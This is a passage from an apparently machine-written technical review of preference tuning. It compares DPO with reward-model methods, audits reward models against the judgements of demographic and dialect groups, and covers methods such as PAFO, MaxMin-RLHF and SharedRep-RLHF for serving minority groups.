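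*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as an experimental design problem. Ten candidate answers to one prompt give 45 possible comparisons, and a small community can label only a few of them. The paper derives bounds on how good the DPO-tuned model will be for a given way of sampling pairs, and uses those bounds to select the most informative pairs. For a group that can label only a few pairs, choosing them this way may help more than changing the training method.

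Training without a reward model can also overfit when labels are few or noisy. Most pairs have only one label, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the model favours the chosen answer more strongly. If a group member would pick B only 60% of the time but happened to pick it when asked, training still pushes the predicted chance of picking B towards 100%. In a large dataset, similar pairs with opposite labels limit this effect, but a few hundred pairs contain too few of these to help much. A reward model can overfit in the same way, but its developers can test it on held-out pairs before it influences the language model, and can then cap its scores or discard it.

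Xu and colleagues measured how sensitive DPO is to its preference pairs on a dataset about safe answers. Starting from a model trained on unrelated instructions, DPO gave safe answers 55% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Further fine-tuning on safe answers from the same dataset raised DPO's figure to 72%. Removing the pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 81%, and also removing those in which both were safe raised it to 96%. But the last step made the model much less helpful, because those pairs showed which of two safe answers was more useful. Discarding pairs in this way would be hard for a small community, which has few to begin with.

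After training, developers can also audit a separate reward model against the group's judgements, or use it to tune a later language model or pick the best of several answers. A DPO-tuned model can do some of this through its implicit reward, as long as the reference model is still available. But Swamy and colleagues found that implicit rewards predicted people's choices less accurately than separate reward models did, even when both had learned from the same pairs and started from the same model. Implicit rewards were also worse at picking the best of many new answers.

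### Direct tuning when user types disagree

A developer serving several groups with one model may want it to maximise their average reward, but DPO on pooled choices follows the Borda count instead, as the previous section explained. Shirali and colleagues asked whether a different loss could maximise average reward without a separate reward model. They assumed ideal data, in which one member of every user type labels every pair.

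Such data allow a consistent loss, which leads to the right model as the data grow. It uses only the pairs on which all types made the same choice. Suppose sighted users prefer A 60% of the time, blind users prefer B 95% of the time, and the two types are equally common. B then leads by 2.94 points for blind users and trails by 0.41 for sighted users, so its average lead is 1.27.

both choose B: 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38

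both choose A: 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03

log(0.38 / 0.03) = 2.54 = 2 × 1.27

The natural logarithm of the ratio of the two kinds of agreement is exactly the number of types times the average lead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each type's odds are e raised to the power of its lead, so multiplying the odds adds the leads. The pooled choices, 67.5% of which favour B, would have given a lead of only 0.73.

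The drawback is that 59% of the pairs go unused because the two users disagreed. This share grows quickly with the number of types. If each type is evenly split on a pair, four types agree on it one time in eight, and ten types agree about once in 500. Shirali and colleagues prove that discarding data is unavoidable with more than three types for any direct method whose loss function depends on the answers only through the probabilities of the language model and the reference model. To be consistent, meaning that it learns the right average, such a loss function must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

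They suggest training a reward model for each type, relabelling the pairs with the average of the models' scores and then running DPO on them. This uses all the data and still avoids reinforcement learning, but it brings back the reward models that DPO was meant to remove, one for each type. A developer who tunes a model for a single group doesn't face the problem, since with one type the loss reduces to ordinary DPO. The problem returns if the group itself contains distinct types, such as cane users and guide dog users.

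Shirali and colleagues also ran an experiment with Llama-3-8B and three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. They measured how often each method ordered two stored answers as the average reward did:

| Training data | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One random type labels each pair | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| All types agree on each label | 93.9% | 71.7% |

Accounting for the types added 4.3 points to each method, while the reward model led DPO by 22 points in both rows. Length is an unusually easy preference for a reward model to learn, so the lead would probably be smaller with real people. The researchers also avoided the waste of data by redrawing the simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed, which can't be done with real annotators.

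### Comparisons from 2024

Early direct comparisons mostly favoured PPO. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 170,000 comparisons of assistant replies. GPT-4 judged the PPO-tuned model's reply better in 42% of cases and the DPO-tuned model's better in 30%, with the rest tied. A larger model solved 15.2% of competitive programming problems before either method was applied, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. In the programming test, PPO's reward came from running the programs, not from a learned reward model, so the result is weak evidence about human preferences.

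Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, gave both methods the same starting model, with 13 billion parameters, and the same pairs. They repeated the comparison on five datasets of up to 60,908 pairs each and averaged the scores over a range of benchmarks:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
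| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The starting model scored 56.8. PPO scored higher than the other method on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, but the choice of dataset changed scores by more than six points under either method. PPO's average advantage includes gains of 2.9 points on coding and 2.3 on safety, and a loss of 2.5 on truthfulness. None of the benchmarks measured how well the answers suited a particular community, but the larger effect of the data is a good reason for a community to improve its preference pairs before worrying about the algorithm.

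### Later work on when the methods diverge

PPO and DPO differ in several ways, so these results couldn't show what caused PPO's lead. Swamy and colleagues isolated the reward model's contribution by using DPO's loss in both arms of their experiment. They trained models from the Pythia series to summarise Reddit posts. In one arm, they trained the summariser directly on human preference pairs. In the other, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and trained the summariser on the best and worst of these. GPT-4o judged the summaries. The arm with the reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when both arms had only a fraction of the data.

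This contradicts the equivalence proof, so one of the proof's assumptions must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues found that several explanations could not fully account for the result. For example, performance hardly improved when they nearly tripled the number of posts on which the reward model ranked new summaries. Their remaining explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write, so the reward model learns its task from fewer pairs. On this account, the second stage then has to search only among language models that are optimal for some simple reward.

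If this explanation is right, the lead should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and two further tests supported this. The lead shrank to about one point for two-word summaries. It disappeared when the reward was word overlap with a particular human-written summary, because a reward model can predict that overlap only with knowledge of the summary.

For a specialised group, the choice between a reward model and DPO depends largely on how simple the group's preferences are. If blind pedestrians mainly care whether a description identifies the obstacle and which side is clear, a reward model could learn this from fairly few of their choices. Swamy and colleagues' result would then favour a reward model trained on the group's own preference pairs over DPO. It doesn't support using a generic reward model, because both methods in the experiment were trained on data from the same people.

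Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out whether RLHF or DPO performs better when the reward model, the language model or both are too limited for their task. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model can't represent the optimal probabilities, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is limited, DPO has the advantage. If both are limited, either method can do better. They confirmed the pattern in small experiments with GPT-2-Large, an older model with 774 million parameters, by freezing parts of one model or the other. These tests used a version of DPO that gets labels for new answers during training.

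A generic reward model resembles the limited reward model in this theory because it can't represent what the group wants, however large it is. This resemblance is probably the best theoretical argument for using DPO on the group's own pairs instead of RLHF with a generic reward model. The analogy is loose, because the theory's reward models are limited by capacity and a generic one is limited by the labels it was trained on. Training the generic model on the group's pairs might be enough to fix it.

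Shi and colleagues also examine what happens when data are scarce. Suppose a preference depends on only k of the d features that a model can detect. In a simplified task with two-token answers, they prove that a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of preference pairs, while DPO's error shrinks only in proportion to d / n. With 50 relevant features out of 1,000, k log d is 345, about a third of d. DPO loses the advantage because its implicit reward mixes the simple preference with the reference model's probabilities. The faster rate requires an estimator that is impractical to compute, and the guarantee for a practical one is weaker. Their experiment also favoured reward models. They trained both methods on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs about safety or general quality, and reward models increasingly outperformed implicit rewards as the number of pairs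 fell. Many communities could supply only about that many pairs, so DPO, though simpler, may learn their preferences less accurately than a reward model would.

Some newer comparisons favour DPO. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system that writes plans for an agent succeeded on 21% of tasks after DPO and on 18% after GRPO. The paper attributes this to the task, because choosing between plans suits a method that learns from pairs. *StatLLaMA* (2026) tried GRPO first on a small model for statistics, then switched to DPO, which produced its most balanced model. Neither case involves a community whose preferences differ from other people's.

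Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared how well five preference-tuning methods, including DPO, PPO and GRPO, worked when models trained on one kind of text had to handle another. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles resembles moving between groups of people in that developers have preferences from one setting and need good answers in another, though the two problems differ. How developers adapted the model to the new setting often mattered more than the tuning method. The most effective approach used artificial preference pairs, which treated a larger model's answer as better than the original human-written one. When Llama-3.1-8B had only supervised fine-tuning with these pairs, an AI judge preferred its news summaries to the human-written ones 83% of the time.

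That figure probably overstates how well the approach works, because the human-written answers were already labelled as worse in the training pairs. The tuned models also produced much less varied answers. For a specialised group, artificial pairs would replace the members' judgement with the larger model's, and the loss of variety would be worst for members whose needs differ from the rest of the group's.

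None of these studies takes a single community and compares DPO on its members' choices with a reward model trained on those choices and a generic reward model. The closest comparison comes from Ivison and colleagues, who used UltraFeedback, an AI-labelled dataset. DPO scored 61.0 on average, PPO with a reward model trained on the same pairs scored 62.2, and PPO with a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and five other datasets scored 61.6. The mixed reward model scored 79.8 on a standard test of reward models, far above the 61.0 of the UltraFeedback-only model, yet it produced a slightly weaker language model. The order could easily be different for blind users or teachers, because general annotators may disagree with a specialised group about the very answers that matter to that group, whereas there was no particular reason to expect the extra datasets to contradict UltraFeedback.

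## Audits of existing reward models against the judgements of different groups

Researchers can check whether a generic reward model contradicts a group's judgements without training anything. They take answers already judged by people whose group is known, score them with published reward models, and compare how often the scores match each group's choices. Such audits have found gaps in agreement between demographic groups, mostly of a few percentage points and sometimes of more than ten. It is harder to establish how much of a gap reflects real differences in what people want.

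### How an audit works

Suppose someone rates four answers to a prompt at 80, 60, 55 and 20 out of 100, and a reward model gives them 1.2, 1.9, 0.4 and −0.3. Four answers make six pairs. The reward model reverses the order of the first two answers and gets the other five pairs right, so it agrees with this person on 83% of pairs. A group's agreement rate pools all its members' pairs:

agreement rate = pairs that the reward model orders as the member did / all pairs that members judged

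A reward model that agrees with 70% of one group's choices and 60% of another's predicts the first group's choices better, but this doesn't show that it has learned the first group's values. Suppose members of one group pick the answer they usually prefer 90% of the time and members of another do so 75% of the time, perhaps because they compared answers that were closer in quality. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly for both groups would still show a 15-point gap. Audits based on people's own conversations are especially prone to this problem because each group asks different questions and sees different answers.

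### Gaps between demographic groups

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) audited nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It used PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people around the world talked to language models, rated the answers and filled in a survey about themselves. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement rates, and how many of the nine models had statistically significant differences between groups (p < 0.05).

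| Attribute | Smallest gap | Median gap | Largest gap | Models with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 10.1 | 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 7.4 | 11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 8 |
| Age | 1.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 8 |
| Education | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Employment status | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 7 |
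| Gender | 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 4 |

In the survey, people's stated priorities also differed most by religion, location and ethnicity. For example, Black and African participants tended to rate creativity, diversity and personalisation as more important than others did. Li and colleagues suggest the reward models' gaps come partly from the uneven recruitment of annotators around the world. They couldn't test this directly because developers seldom document who gave the feedback. The choice of preference data seems to matter, since two reward models built on the same base model had religion gaps of 14.9 and 9.9 points.

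These gaps need careful reading because the difference between the highest and lowest group grows with the number of groups, even when the groups do not truly differ. If every group's true rate of agreement with the reward model were 65%, and the audit had 400 independent pairs from each group, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points among three groups and about 7 among ten. Li and colleagues' breakdown has ten religious categories but only three genders. One model's gap was 14.9 points for religion and 8.1 for location, yet the statistical evidence of a difference was far stronger for location. This suggests that some of the widest religion gaps involve small groups.

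The significance tests account for the number and size of the groups, but they treat every pair as independent. One person's ratings of four answers produce six related pairs, so the p-values are probably too small. The smallest p-values, such as those for location and ethnicity, would be hard to explain this way.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, and compared the average rewards for each group's answers. Answers written from a non-religious perspective averaged −6.33, for example, against −7.08 for a Muslim perspective and −7.23 for a Buddhist one. The reward model was scoring GPT-4o's idea of each group, which may be a caricature. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in answers from language models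 posing as those people.

*Reward Model Perspectives* compares reward models with groups' opinions rather than with the groups' ratings of answers. Its main source is OpinionQA, which contains 493 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys and responses from 60 demographic groups. The study had seven open reward models score each answer option and converted the scores into shares that add up to 100%. It measured how close these shares were to each group's responses on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

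The choice of reward model affected this measure more than the choice of group. On PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. However, the models ranked the groups in a fairly consistent order. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups, but only 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for US citizenship. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worst.

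Part of this consistency may come from the way the study turns scores into shares. Suppose a group splits 40/30/20/10 over four ordered responses. A reward model that gives all four the same score produces equal shares and gets 0.83 on the study's scale. A model that ranks all four in the group's order, with scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0, puts 86% on the top response and gets only 0.72. Reward models with nearly equal scores would therefore seem to match groups whose members disagree, and to misrepresent groups with strong shared views, whatever those views were. This could partly explain the poor match with people at the political extremes.

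### An audit that changes only the dialect

Researchers can control for different groups asking different questions by keeping the content fixed. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (*Rejected Dialects*, 2025) did this for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They took 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and used rules to rewrite the prompts and both answers in African American Language. They then checked whether 17 reward models still gave the preferred answer the higher score.

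Accuracy fell for every model, by four percentage points on average and seven at most, and the fall was significant for 12 of them. On a prompt asking for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN in mainstream English, but reversed that order in the rewritten version. Mire and colleagues scored DPO-tuned models by their implicit rewards, and the three with DPO in their names lost five, two and one points.

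The reward models also scored mainstream English higher overall, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations on the rewritten texts, depending on the model. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored a mainstream English answer above one in African American Language. A language model tuned with these reward models would learn to reply in mainstream English.

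The results for human-written texts were much less clear. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly social media posts paired with mainstream English versions. Six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant difference. The results may differ partly because these texts had no prompts and didn't resemble assistant answers, and partly because of the rewriting rules. In an earlier evaluation of one set of rules, linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated the output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness, so some of the rewritten texts could have scored low because they were awkward.

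Mire and colleagues did not ask speakers of African American Language which answers they preferred. They assumed that the original labels still hold after the text is rewritten in the dialect. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that reward models score the same content less reliably in the dialect, but it can't show whether speakers want different content. Some speakers may not want replies in the dialect either. In a study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English, on measures that included trustworthiness.

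### Whether information about the user changes the scores

A reward model might rank answers wrongly for a group only because the prompt doesn't identify the user. *Reward Model Perspectives* tested this by adding demographic information in three ways: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question with the group as its answer. The changes were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes of 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064, where 0.1 usually counts as small. Most reward models matched the target group better without the added text. On a separate test of stereotypes, the added text made two models more likely to reward stereotyped statements and one less likely.

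The study gathered most of its data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond better. A demographic label is also a poor description of what someone wants. Knowing that a user was born female gives a reward model little basis for scoring one answer about science policy above another, whereas "I am blind and walking" gives it a clear reason to score a description higher if it locates the obstacle.

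Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested reward models on needs that the prompt makes clear. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 instances has four answers to the same basic request. The answers differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, and for each one a language model wrote a prompt that made it the most suitable of the four. In an instance about the definition of armed robbery, a terse, formal answer is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

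A reward model that ignored the stated need would rank the four answers in the same order for all four prompts. It would get exactly 50% of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the best answer 25% of the time, the same as random guessing. The best results among 24 model configurations were 69.97% for pairwise comparisons and 49.27% for picking the best answer. Reward models therefore respond to a stated need, but even the best one picked the wrong answer about half the time.

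Zhou and Li also compared a separate reward model with a DPO-tuned model from the same family, Tülu 3. The reward model got 62.7% of the comparisons right, while the DPO model's implicit reward got 55.4%, barely above chance. This fits Swamy and colleagues' earlier finding that implicit rewards predict choices less accurately than separate reward models do. The comparison tested the DPO model only as a judge, so it doesn't show that the model's own answers adapt poorly.

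Slightly rewording a prompt often changed how a model ranked the answers. The reward model with the best pairwise score kept the same order across three phrasings of a prompt 58% of the time. The model that was best at picking one answer from four, a large language model that ranked them all at once, kept the same order 16% of the time. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, so the benchmark measures sensitivity to explicit requests about style. Real users may express their needs less clearly.

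Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Personalized RewardBench*, where the reward model has to work out what the user needs. The 2,830 questions come from different users, and each question has a list of points that a good answer for that user should cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them. On a five-point scale for meeting the user's needs, human raters gave the answers that covered the points 4.8 to 4.9 and the others about 1.5. Both kinds scored well for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

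Random guessing would get 50% right. Without any information about the user, the best result was 75.94%, by Gemini-3-Flash on lifestyle questions. With the list of points, the same model got 98% to 99% right, so the answers are easy to tell apart once the need is known. The 76% overstates how well reward models can guess personal needs, because some points on the lists, such as advice to talk to one's supervisor about a problem at work, would improve the answer for almost anyone. The rejected answers also scored somewhat lower for general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones.

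Ma and colleagues found that supplying a profile built from a user's earlier questions did not reliably improve accuracy. Average accuracy fell when the profile was put straight into the prompt. When a separate model first used the profile to infer what the user needed, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the result without a profile. For reward models trained to use personal information, a profile improved 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but only five with a 3-billion-parameter one.

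These results suggest stating a blind user's needs explicitly, for example "say where the obstacle is and which side is clear". With only an identity label or old messages, the reward model has to infer those needs, and current reward models are not good at that.

### What users and reward models favour in refusals

Reward models' scores can also differ from the judgements of users in general. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate replies to requests that could be harmless or harmful depending on the reason for them. Each participant received a reason, such as collecting jokes for a coffee-table book or looking for jokes to use offensively, and rated the reply for helpfulness, frustration and other qualities. The replies ranged from flat refusal to full compliance and included partial compliance, which gives general information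 without actionable details and never openly refuses.

Participants liked full compliance best, whatever the reason for the request. Of the refusal styles, they preferred partial compliance, which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Five reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, often scored partial compliance lowest of those styles. When the stated reason was malicious, several of them gave flat refusals the top score.

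Developers may have good reason to reject some of these preferences, since participants also wanted models to comply with malicious requests. The participants were playing assigned roles, and someone who receives a deliberately vague reply may not notice what is missing. The choice between styles of refusal is less contentious, because if a developer has already decided to withhold the details, a reward model that favours a flat refusal makes the experience worse without necessarily making anyone safer.

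Zheng and colleagues didn't balance their sample by demographic group or compare groups, so their result isn't evidence that reward models misrepresent a minority. Their study shows why an audit of a specialised group needs a comparison group. If a reward model disagrees with blind users on 35% of pairs and with sighted users on 35% of the same pairs, the model may be poor for everyone.

### How much group membership explains

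A gap between groups can also come from noise in people's choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often have no stable preference about the complex questions that matter most in preference tuning, and that researchers should establish whether one exists before personalising. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a position paper, treats disagreement in preference data as an expression of real differences in values and argues that datasets should preserve it. Each view could be right for different pairs of responses, and asking the same person to judge a pair twice helps to show which applies.

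Suppose 70% of a group's choices between two answers, A and B, favour B. This could be because 70% of the members always choose B and the rest always choose A, or because each member has a 70% chance of choosing B. If researchers asked again later, everyone would repeat their choice in the first case, but only 58% would in the second. A single reward model for the whole group would mispredict one subgroup's choices in the first case. In the second, no information about the members would predict their choices better than the 70% figure does.

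To test whether a gap between groups exceeds chance, researchers can shuffle people's group labels many times and recalculate the gap each time. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to a model that predicted how 5,002 annotators would judge whether online comments were toxic. One version of the model had extra components for the annotators' real groups by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and another had the same components but with annotators assigned to groups at random.

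The real groups gave no significant improvement. For women, the accuracy score was 62.2 with no group information, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. The model had already learned each annotator's habits from an average of about 22 judgements, so the result shows only that group membership added nothing to what the model had learned from those judgements.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model predicts people's judgements better when it is given their age, gender, race and education. They trained Llama 3 8B, with the same kind of output layer as a reward model, on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 people. For people whose judgements the model had never seen, these attributes gave almost no improvement over the text alone. For people in the training data, the attributes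 helped somewhat, but an identifying number for each person helped far more. Much of the benefit from the attributes went to people with a unique combination of them, which worked like an identifying number.

These results are compatible with real differences between groups. Suppose two equally large groups give answers to a survey question that follow bell curves with the same spread. If group membership explains 10% of the variation, as political views do for attitudes to gender roles, a random member of the higher-scoring group gives a higher answer than a random member of the other group 68% of the time. At 1.5%, the figure in *When Synthetic Users Fail* for political views and confidence in banks, this falls to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A large survey could detect either difference, but neither is large enough to predict much about a particular person.

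The appropriate test therefore depends on what the developer wants to predict. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) uses three of the same five rating tasks, but builds its targets from the distribution of each group's ratings of a text. A developer tuning one model for a whole community needs group-level information like this, whereas one adapting a model to each user would usually learn more from that user's earlier choices. The experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues are evidence against using broad demographic labels to adapt a model to individual users.

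### From demographic groups to communities with a shared need

The audits by Li and colleagues and in *Reward Model Perspectives* divided people by characteristics such as age, religion and income. Neither compared a reward model's scores with the preferences of blind users, readers with intellectual disabilities or teachers. Employment status in PRISM separates people in work from those who are unemployed or retired, but doesn't distinguish between occupations. *Reward Model Perspectives* found that the reward models it tested did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, but that test measured stereotyping, not how well the models matched disabled people's preferences. Researchers have tested automatic evaluators on blind users' needs in separate work.

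The weak results for demographics may not carry over to an audit of such a community. Blind pedestrians share a need to know where the car is, whereas women may have little in common that affects how they rate the politeness of an email. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) expected group information to be more useful when the text concerns the group, and cited evidence that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic. By the same reasoning, blindness should predict preferences well for street descriptions and badly for poems. An audit that averages over all kinds of prompt could therefore miss a large gap between the reward model's scores and blind users' judgements on the few kinds that matter to them.

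An agreement rate also does not measure how strongly the reward model favours the answer the group rejected, even though tuning amplifies any such preference. Two reward models could therefore agree with a group on the same share of answer pairs but produce very different language models.

In Ma and colleagues' results, a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark was only loosely related to how well the model it tuned met users' needs. They used each of six reward models to tune a small language model with reinforcement learning, then had a larger model judge how well the answers met each user's needs. The untuned model averaged 0.14 out of 1. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy, about 54%, raised this to 0.33, the second-best result, while one with 66% accuracy lowered it to 0.08, the worst. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the tuned model's score was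 0.37. This was higher than for two earlier personalised tests, but a correlation of this size often arises by chance with only six models. They also set the KL penalty to zero, which probably made the outcomes more erratic than ordinary tuning would.

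## Training experiments that fit a model to a group

An audit can show that a reward model ranks answers wrongly for a group, but not how to correct the model. The simplest correction is to train it further on choices made by the group's members. In simulations this helps the group a lot but harms everyone else, so researchers have looked for ways to serve several groups with one model. Some of their methods keep the reward model and others tune the language model directly.

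### Further training on the group's own pairs

The clearest test of this correction is an ablation in *PAFO*, which used two sets of simulated users. In Personal-LLM, 100 users judged answers by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models, and the 15 who agreed least with the others formed the minority. In DSP, 60% of the 500 users preferred an academic style and 25% a business style, while three minority styles, including a literary one, had 5% each. Every user supplied 20 preference pairs for training. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each reward model ranked as the user did.

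| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no user information | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Pooled, with user information | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| The same, trained further on minority pairs | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

The generic reward model in the first row did much worse than guessing for the minority on DSP, presumably because it had learned to favour the majority's styles. Adding an identifier for each user and a few examples of past preferences closed much of the gap. Further training on the minority's pairs then added 13 to 16 points. On Personal-LLM this took only 300 pairs, although the model had already learned from 2,000 pairs in total.

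The majority's accuracy fell by 15 points on one dataset and 29 on the other. That drop would be unacceptable to a company with a single model for all its customers, but it matters less to an organisation of blind people that tunes a model for its own members.

PAFO is designed to keep part of the gain in a single model that serves everyone. It trains a specialist for each minority group and uses the pooled model as the majority's specialist. A student model, which starts as a copy of one minority specialist, then learns from all the pairs. Its two targets on each pair are the user's recorded choice and the probability that the specialist for the user's group assigns to that choice. Developers therefore need group labels during training but not afterwards.

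The student did better than the pooled model with user information for both groups on both datasets, but it kept only about a third of the specialist's gain for the minority. A much simpler method, giving minority pairs 10% to 30% more weight in training, did nearly as well. On Personal-LLM, it got 220 of the 300 minority test pairs right, compared with 225 for PAFO. On DSP, PAFO led by about two points for each group.

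These minorities were easy to learn because each Personal-LLM pair compared a user's favourite of eight answers with their least favourite. The settings also made nearly every user's preferences follow just one of the ten reward models, so the 15 minority users may represent only one or two distinct tastes. The study had no human audit, and it tested reward models without using them to tune a language model.

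### Finding the groups and protecting the worst-off

Developers often don't know which group an annotator belongs to. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed alongside their lower bound on a group's loss, needs only a record of which choices came from the same person and the number of groups to look for. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each person to the model that gives their choices the highest probability. Suppose someone made three choices, to which one reward model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and another gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The products are 0.50 and 0.12, so the person joins the first model's group. Each reward model then trains on the choices of the people assigned to it, and the two steps repeat until the groups stop changing. This is a version of expectation–maximisation, a standard way of sorting unlabelled data into clusters.

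The language model is then trained to help whichever group is worst off. In each round, every group's reward model scores the current answers, and reinforcement learning raises the score of the group with the lowest average. Shirali and colleagues' objection that choices alone can't show which group is worst off applies to this step.

In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues tuned GPT-2 to write film reviews. The simulated annotator preferred positive reviews in 80% of the preference pairs and short reviews in the other 20%. Tuning with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This case is unusually easy because one review can satisfy both groups. By contrast, a two-sentence street description that covers the light and the café tables has no room to mention the blocked pavement.

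A larger test used Tülu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 play users of two kinds. The grouping step put every user in the right cluster by the fourth round. Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how a single reward model did as the mix of users became less even:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
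| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the harm to the minority occurred at a ratio of only 2:1, where the minority lost 22 points and the majority gained six. A group therefore doesn't have to be tiny for a pooled reward model to misrepresent it.

The tuned models show a smaller difference. GPT-4 compared their answers to 50 prompts with the untuned model's answers. Across three pairs of groups, the MaxMin-RLHF model won 56% to 60% of comparisons for the minority, while models tuned with a 10:1 reward model won 45% to 46%. But the grouping step appears to have used an even mix of users, so the single reward model trained on a 1:1 mix is the fairer comparison. Models tuned with that reward model won 52% to 54% for the same groups. With only 50 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about seven points, so it is uncertain whether MaxMin-RLHF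 does better than a single reward model trained on a 1:1 mix.

### When the minority is small

MaxMin-RLHF trains each reward model on one group's pairs, so a small group gets a poor reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review test with smaller minorities and found that, under MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups scored about equally well only once the minority reached about 20%.

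Their alternative assumes that groups share some of their tastes. A frozen language model turns each answer into features, a shared layer condenses these into a few dimensions, and each group has its own weights for combining the dimensions into a score. Preference pairs from all groups train the shared layer. In the analysis, the bound on a group's estimation error shrinks with the square root of the total number of pairs, whereas the bound for MaxMin-RLHF shrinks with the square root of the number from that group alone. If the group supplies 100 pairs out of 10,000, the MaxMin-RLHF bound is ten times larger, constants aside. The result can't hold for arbitrarily small groups, because a group's weights can't be determined without any pairs from that group.

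Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews and on grade-school maths problems. For the maths problems, the majority mostly wanted short solutions and the minority mostly wanted guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score for the tuned model's answers.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
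| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A model tuned on the groups' true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths. On reviews, sharing features helped at every minority size, and most at 1%. On maths, it helped for minorities of up to 10%, and most at 5%, but the separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%. A shared layer with few dimensions may lose some of what distinguishes a group, which matters more when the group has enough data to learn from directly. MaxMin-RLHF also scored better on maths with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, so chance differences between training runs may be larger than the reported margins of 0.002 to 0.004.

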